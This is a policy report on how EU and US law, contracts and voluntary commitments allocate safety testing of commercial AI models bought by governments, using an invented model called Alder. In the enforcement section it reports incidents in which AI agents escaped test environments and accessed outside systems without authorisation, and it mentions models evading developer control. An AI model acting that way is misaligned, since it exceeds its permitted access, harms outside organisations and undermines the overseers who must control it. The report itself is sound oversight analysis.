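# Who must test commercial AI models that governments adopt, and when

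## From developer to government: the stages at which testing can be required

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Large language models, which write and analyse text and computer code, are the best-known kind. A few private companies train the most capable ones and sell them on the open market, and governments are now among the customers.

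In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government and negotiates prices for commercial AI models under a programme called OneGov. K. Sophie Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) reports a September deal under which agencies pay for OpenAI's chatbot by use. In October GSA announced a 40% discount on Anthropic's Claude models, also priced by use and with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Neither company had built its product to a government specification.

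Someone should check a commercial AI model for safety before government officials rely on it, but it is harder to say who is legally required to do so, and when. Several organisations handle a model before officials use it, and each knows things the others do not. In this report, safety evaluation means testing whether a model or product could cause harm, as distinct from how well it performs.

### One model and three buyers

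Alder is an invented example of a commercial AI model. Its developer, a private company, trains it on a large body of text, tests it and releases it. Customers can use Alder through the developer's chat assistant, through an online connection that lets other companies' software send it questions, or by licensing a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds.

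A benefits agency buys claims-handling software from an integrator, a company that sells products built on another firm's model, so the agency never deals with the developer. The software sends each claim to Alder with the integrator's standing instructions and extracts from the benefit rules. A case officer then sees a draft recommendation.

A public hospital buys subscriptions to the chat assistant for writing letters and minutes. Within a month, some of its doctors are pasting in patient notes and asking about drug interactions.

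An armed force obtains Alder through a defence contractor, which installs a copy of the weights on a closed network. Analysts use the model to summarise and rank intelligence reports.

When the developer then releases an improved version, the hospital's assistant changes overnight, the benefits software changes when the integrator switches to the new version, and the copy on the military network stays the same.

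Real supply chains are similar. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the user's settings alter it again. Each party can usually see and control only the part it manages. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts these parties into four legal roles: the model's developer, the fine-tuner (who trains an existing model further on specialist material), the integrator and the deployer. A deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, so all three of Alder's buyers are deployers. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a hospital that built its own tool on Alder would be both integrator and deployer.

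### Model and system

Alder's weights are a model, while the chat assistant, the claims software and the analysts' tool are three AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in academic papers, laws and technical standards. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes one only with further parts, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's help desk, AI agents, which are products in which a model carries out tasks with some independence, typically count as systems because they will usually have an interface.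 Under Recital 100, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system that can serve a variety of purposes is a general-purpose AI system, and people may use it directly. The hospital's chat assistant fits that description.

The line matters because legislators attach different obligations to either side of it, and it is easy to apply a remedy to the wrong side. Sun and colleagues give two cases. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application that produced obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not address personal data that may already have been embedded in the model.

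Why can't a good test of the model settle the matter for every system built on it? Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, answer with a hypothetical pair of clinical products that share identical weights. One passes the doctor's question straight to the model and shows the first reply. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Put the same question about a drug interaction to both, and the behaviour differs in a way that matters to the patient. Yet a test of the weights alone has to give both products the same mark. They write this as

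B = f(M, S, C)

where B is behaviour in use, M the model's weights, S the scaffolding (instructions, memory, document search, interface and tools) and C the context, meaning the users, the task and the human oversight. Knowing M does not fix B unless S and C are held constant or make no difference. Between a benefits office and an intelligence unit they are not constant, and it would be surprising if they made no difference.

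The argument rests almost entirely on logic, but some evidence shows how large the differences get. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three leading models under four kinds of scaffolding. Instructions designed to help users check the model's answers lifted one model to the top score on that measure and had no measurable effect on another. A safeguard that works with one model may therefore do nothing with its replacement. The experiment was small and concerned a single property, but Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, similarly concluded from 60,112 scored evaluations of six models that each configuration needs its own test.

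*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI Snake Oil, goes further. It argues that, with few exceptions, people can't ask a safety question about a model until they have specified a context. Their best example is the phishing email, which reads like any other email asking someone to open a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make exceptions for outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

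That seems too strong as a guide for public buyers. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. It sets aside overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, which is the hospital's problem, and accepts that studying models makes sense there. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more modestly that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. There is also a reason to test models that doesn't depend on the buyer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training establishes dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents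 against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs.

The developer could test whether Alder can break into a computer network, which the benefits agency might not learn from a year of testing its claims software. But the developer's test might not reveal that the software misreads the rule on part-time earnings.

### Four points at which a duty can arise

The developer knows most about the model, while the government agency adopting it knows most about how it will be used. The timing of a test therefore largely determines what the tester can know.

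The earliest stage at which testing can be required is before a company releases or sells a model or product. Such a test is called a pre-market assessment. In EU law the relevant event is "placing on the market", the first time a company makes the model or system available in the Union, whether by online connection, download or physical copy. At this point the developer holds nearly all the information, including the weights, the training data and the results of its own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that independent evaluators need both access to the model and the developer's permission. The developer can foresee general hazards, such as a model that helps to write malicious software, but it doesn't know every use, and Alder's developer has never heard of the benefits agency. The integrator knows about the agency, and it releases its claims software later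 than the developer releases the model. By then the integrator has stated an intended purpose, the use for which it offers the product, and can test against it. But it did not train the model, and much of what it knows about Alder comes from the developer's documentation.

The next stage is procurement-time assessment, which means evaluation before a public body signs a contract or accepts delivery. The buyer now knows the use in outline and has bargaining power that it lacks at other stages, because it can decline to sign. The seller still holds the technical information, or whatever part of it the developer passed on. Central purchasing complicates this. GSA runs USAi, a shared platform through which federal agencies reach commercial models. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) quotes a GSA official who presents it as a way to take acquisition and testing off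 agencies' hands so that their staff "can just rapidly turn the key". That may well spare dozens of agencies the same work. But a central platform is further from the use, and a price agreement with no minimum purchase can exist before any agency has decided what it wants the model for. Even a direct buyer can be wrong about the use, as the hospital was when it signed for letters and minutes.

The deployer is responsible for a deployment-time assessment, which takes place before first real use and in the setting of that use. Nobody upstream can know, as the deployer does, which staff will rely on the output, whose cases they handle, how rushed they are and who can overrule the machine. The deployer may also have the right test data. Teichmann gives the example of a hospital that validates a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data, which the model's maker could not do for every customer.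 However, a deployer that reaches a proprietary model through an online connection can see its inputs and outputs but cannot examine its workings. First use may also go unnoticed, as at the hospital where no manager decided that doctors should ask Alder about drug interactions.

The last point at which testing can be required is when the model or its use later changes. If the developer alters the model, the developer knows what changed and the deployer knows what depends on the model, so neither has the full picture unless they talk. The deployer may also change the use while the model stays the same. The military copy of Alder is frozen, for example, but if analysts stop using it to summarise reports and start using it to propose targets, the earlier test does not cover the new use.

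### Equipment that a state orders

Public bodies have long bought dangerous equipment, and they usually start from its intended use. An armed force that commissions a radar specifies what the radar must do, in what weather, and how often it may fail. Its engineers review the design while the contractor is still working on it. They test prototypes against the written requirements, and the force can refuse delivery if the finished radar falls short. The body that knows how the equipment will be used therefore also sets the tests, and it can demand changes while they are still cheap.

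*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the term "downstream" for the safety engineering that goes with this tradition. Engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models is largely "upstream". It examines whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever product the model ends up in.

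Alder exists before a government sets its requirements. Government buyers can choose it, configure it, restrict it or turn it down, but they cannot have it redesigned. They can still negotiate, but mostly over the terms of use, and the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was reportedly of that kind. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the department insisted on using the company's existing model for "all lawful purposes". Governments also buy trucks ready-made, but a truck, unlike Alder, has a fairly definite purpose, and its maker can test for that purpose before any army buys it.

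### Legal duties, contract terms and voluntary commitments

Suppose Alder's developer tests whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. It might do so because a statute requires it, because it promised the armed force in a contract, or because it announced on its website that it would. The test could be identical in each case, but the reason for it determines who can act if the developer never runs it.

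A legal duty binds everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority or court can enforce it. A contract term binds only the parties who signed, for as long as the contract runs, and the usual remedies are suspension, termination or money. A company can ordinarily revise or drop a voluntary commitment. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn against treating such instruments as interchangeable. Voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than any statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it. A statute may also create a duty but leave its operation to rules that nobody has written yet.

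A contract can give the government the right to test a model, as GSA's new AI clause does. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Under the clause, the government may suspend use of a language model at any time and may run automated assessments of it for bias, truthfulness and safety, but it is not required to run them. The contractor must give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that, for example, weakens the model's safeguards. After critical comments from industry, GSA largely removed its language on "unbiased AI principles" and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers.

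Voluntary commitments tend to be looser still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that has reached a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". That information "may include" evaluation results. Because this is only an aim, the developer could share nothing without breaching the policy.

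There is a lot of AI policy, but little of it binds developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In most of these jurisdictions, governments that want to know how Alder behaves have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish, what they can secure by contract, or their own tests.

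## What EU law requires of a model's developer before sale

The EU is an exception because Chapter V of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. The duty applies to the model itself, so it is the same whether the customer is a ministry, a bank or an individual. Only the European Commission enforces the chapter, through its AI Office. The duty to evaluate does not cover most general-purpose models, and public buyers have no general right to see the results.

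### Which models the duty covers

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute instead, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations, roughly the amount needed for a model with a billion parameters, and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

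The duty to evaluate applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale through products built on them. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold as technology advances, and its July 2025 guidelines use 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

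Suppose training Alder takes 3 × 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate is high enough. The first legal duty can therefore arise before there is a model to test. The notification covers the compute estimate and the method behind it, but need not include safety results.

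The developer may reply that Alder, despite its size, is not among the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the danger, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. That seems right for a model whose weights customers can copy, since a customer might remove the safeguards.

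### What counts as placing a model on the market

Chapter V applies to whoever first supplies a model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and wherever they are based. The European Commission counts online connections, downloads, chatbots and copies installed on a customer's own machines as ways of supplying a model. All three of Alder's routes to its buyers therefore qualify, although the Act's military exclusion complicates the third.

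The Act can also apply to a company that sells nothing. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The European Commission (2024) explained in an earlier set of questions and answers that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act could apply to Alder's developer if it put an internal tool built on Alder into service for its own staff.

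IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The line between research and internal use is unclear at a company whose engineers work with its unreleased models every day, and this is already a practical problem for the AI Office.

Some developers outside Europe may exclude the EU from the places where customers can use their model. If they do so clearly, then under the guidelines, whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU counts as the model's provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that built a tool on such a model could owe the developer's duties itself, without the training data or test records needed to meet them.

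### What the developer must test, and when

Article 53 applies to developers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also provide documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The article requires developers to record their test results but doesn't prescribe any safety test. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open licence are exempt from both documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

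The testing requirement is in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. The text, in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires developers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether these stem from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

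Article 55 requires Alder's developer to test for systemic risks using current methods, but it lists no particular experiments and sets no pass mark.

According to the European Commission, assessment runs continuously from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions, which surely include release. If the developer later improves Alder, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the existing assessment continues and the developer has to keep it current. The developer runs the tests, judges the results and releases the model without needing a certificate or official permission at any point.

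### The Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail that Article 55 lacks. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The code's Safety and Security chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs first writes a framework, a standing document that explains how it will keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written by the nonprofit evaluator METR from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, has sections on monitoring after release, reports about each model, and who inside the company is responsible for each risk.

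The developer then identifies the risks a given model poses. The chapter lists four that the developer must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others. For each risk, it gathers evidence, including model evaluations, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with acceptance criteria from its own framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

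The developer records all this in a model report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on sale. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, reports serious incidents and updates the report when its conclusions no longer hold. The weak point is that each developer writes its own acceptance criteria, so two companies could find the same risk in their models and reach different decisions while both following the Code.

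Outside testers are supposed to compensate for some of this. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules. These evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's internal calculations and to versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer may skip outside evaluation if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Wikipedia's article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that similarity depends on benchmark scores and on characteristics such as architecture, which a developer typically knows only for its own models. So Alder's developer could rely on an outside evaluation of Alder's predecessor. That is sensible for a minor revision, but much less so if a modest gain in general ability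 brings a new skill at breaking into networks.

The Code carries more legal weight than an ordinary voluntary commitment because the underlying duties are binding. A developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The Commission then focuses on whether the developer follows the Code, and good adherence may reduce a fine. But signing does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

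Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, according to PPC Land, but they must still meet every duty in Article 55. The Commission expects them to explain how their own methods meet those duties, for instance by comparing the methods with the Code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

### When a ministry fine-tunes the model

A public body that wants a model to know its own material can fine-tune an existing model on its files. The Commission treats the customer as a provider, with a developer's duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test it again uses compute, and counts the customer as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen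 only in exceptional circumstances.

Some arithmetic shows how exceptional. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. Say that Alder has 200 billion parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens. That gives the 3 × 10^25 operations assumed above, and a third of it is 10^25. A ministry fine-tunes all of Alder's parameters in one pass over two billion tokens of case files and guidance, which is a great deal of paper. Its compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9), or 2.4 × 10^21 operations. This is about one four-thousandth of the threshold. To become a provider, the ministry would need more than eight trillion tokens.

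The ministry may not know how much compute was used to train Alder. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about 1,400 times what the ministry used. If the ministry did exceed that threshold, it would have to notify the Commission and comply with all of Article 55.

This rule spares public bodies obligations that few could meet, but the compute threshold measures only how much training took place, not what it taught the model. A short round of fine-tuning could teach Alder to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to treat superseded guidance as current, while using far less compute than the threshold. According to the guidelines, a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones. Alder's developer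 can foresee that customers will fine-tune the model, but it has never seen the ministry's files. Chapter V does not require anyone to test the ministry's version as such, although separate rules may apply if the ministry uses it for a high-risk purpose.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

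The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The main subjects were protection against security threats, access for independent testers and monitoring after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

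During testing in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

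The Act may not apply to these incidents. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission, however, told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation and an unreleased model is not yet a product on the market.

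The disagreement may depend on which model escaped. The guidelines treat later versions from the same developer and the same training run as one model, so a new version of a model already on sale is arguably covered while it is still in the laboratory. A model from a new training run, which nobody has released or put to use, looks much more like exempt research. If that reading is correct, the AI Office has the least authority over a new model in the months before its first sale, when a pre-market assessment would be most useful.

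According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If it withdrew or recalled Alder, the benefits agency could lose its claims software at short notice because of a fault unrelated to benefits.

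### What reaches the public buyer

There is a decent case for relying on the developer's tests. Chapter V requires the developer to test once, on everybody's behalf, for dangers that no benefits agency would find by testing its own software, and it lets a regulator investigate the results. The agency gets this protection without having to negotiate for it.

The agency does not get the results. The model report goes to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information. The Code asks developers to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The information for downstream companies under Article 53 goes to those who intend to build the model into a system, such as the integrator. The agency has no right to it because it is the integrator's customer. The hospital that subscribes to the chat assistant is in the same position.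 But a public body that builds its own tool on Alder can ask for this documentation, and downstream providers have a right to complain to the AI Office if a developer breaks the rules.

The tests also leave out most of what these buyers need to know. An error in the rule on part-time earnings may cost thousands of people money, but it arises from one product in one country and is not specific to the most advanced models. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on fundamental rights, so a bias in every product built on Alder might count. But such a bias is not one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, so the developer would first have to identify it as a systemic risk.

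A smaller model may come with no safety testing. If the agency's supplier switches from Alder to a cheaper model trained with 10^24 operations, and the Commission has not designated that model, its developer has no duty under Article 55. Public bodies may prefer small models because they can run them on their own servers and keep citizens' data in-house, but the developers of these models often did not have to evaluate them for safety.

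Even for the largest models, the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point this out in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the figures for training compute and the evaluation results.

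## Government testing before release in the United States

No U.S. federal law requires developers to test general-purpose models before selling them. The federal government does test some of the most capable models before public release, because developers submit them voluntarily. Two states, California and New York, have passed laws that bind developers, but these mainly require disclosure.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

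Most of this testing takes place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a non-regulatory body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, but Desmarais, in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*, notes that CAISI did not explain what had changed.

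CAISI looks for national security risks, chiefly whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Developers often give it a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what the model is able to do. The version on sale might refuse to write malicious software even if it could, and attackers may find a way around the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably draw on knowledge of real weapons and network weaknesses that a company's own staff may not see. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

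By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, even though it can't demand access to them. OpenAI, for instance, gave the government GPT-5.5 before its public release, according to a company executive whom Desmarais quotes. CAISI did not say which models it had evaluated, so a public buyer can't tell from the total whether anyone in government has examined the model it is about to use.

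If a model does badly in testing, the developer decides what to do about it. NIST presents the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no pass mark or power to delay a release. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a recall. American officials have informal influence, since most of these companies want federal contracts and none would want a public warning from the Commerce Department. The extent of that influence would become clear only if a developer wanted to release a model that CAISI thought dangerous, and no such dispute has become public.

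### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which adds a second route for testing, limited to models' cyberattack and cyber defence capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required several departments to build a classified set of tests within 60 days and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

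The order also told the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

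Alder's developer can check its own records to see whether the model meets the EU's compute threshold, but the American threshold is classified, so the developer has to ask the government. The American method still has advantages, because it measures what a model can do and because a developer that doesn't know the test questions can't train its model to do well or badly on them.

The order expressly provides that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Even if the NSA concluded that Alder could break into a bank's network, the order would not give anyone the power to stop the release. The government might still be able to act under existing legal powers, which the order leaves in place.

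The administration has not published the framework, so it is hard to say how it works in practice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials met the deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

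The framework may also expand to cover powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House was preparing to add them in August, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Testing these models before release is especially valuable because a developer can't recall copies that people already have. But the White House has to persuade developers to participate. In late June, it was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review after OpenAI, Google and others had done so, Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

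### The White House accord and its deadlines

The summer's hacking incidents led to further promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord concerns how companies check themselves, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, each company should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should ensure that models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that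 someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer commitment on their board committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the same day to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for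 finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline and still release a new model in January, before its audit is finished.

An auditor who examines a company's controls checks whether its monitoring works and whether staff act on what it finds. The auditor may or may not test the model, and could approve a well-run process even if the company's latest model is dangerous in a way the process was never designed to detect.

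Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to its text, the accord's measures might eventually become law, but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

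A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. By the time the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to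 $1 million for each violation.

The Act requires testing only indirectly, by making a developer follow its own framework. If the framework includes tests of a model's hacking ability before release, a developer that skips them breaks the law. The Act doesn't prescribe an experiment, an outside evaluator or a pass mark, and no official has to approve the release. California has thus made part of a formerly voluntary commitment enforceable, though the developer still decides how much to promise. It can reduce its legal exposure by writing a vaguer framework, provided the framework still covers the topics in the Act.

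New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. Like California's law, it will require disclosure without prescribing a test. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

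Alder is large enough that the EU requires it to be tested, but it falls below California's threshold, so California does not even require its developer to publish a report.

### Outside evaluators within the companies

Some developers let outsiders work inside the company, which no American law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

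A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) listed similar agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who works inside the company, unlike one with only online access to the model, can see how staff run a test and whether the published account matches it. Some redactions are plainly necessary, since a full report on how a model helps to make a pathogen would itself be dangerous, but they are hard to judge because readers can't see what they hide. A delay of a few weeks could mean that a report appears after customers have started to rely on the model. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because a bank can't decide which examiners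 to admit or on what terms.

### The arguments for and against relying on cooperation

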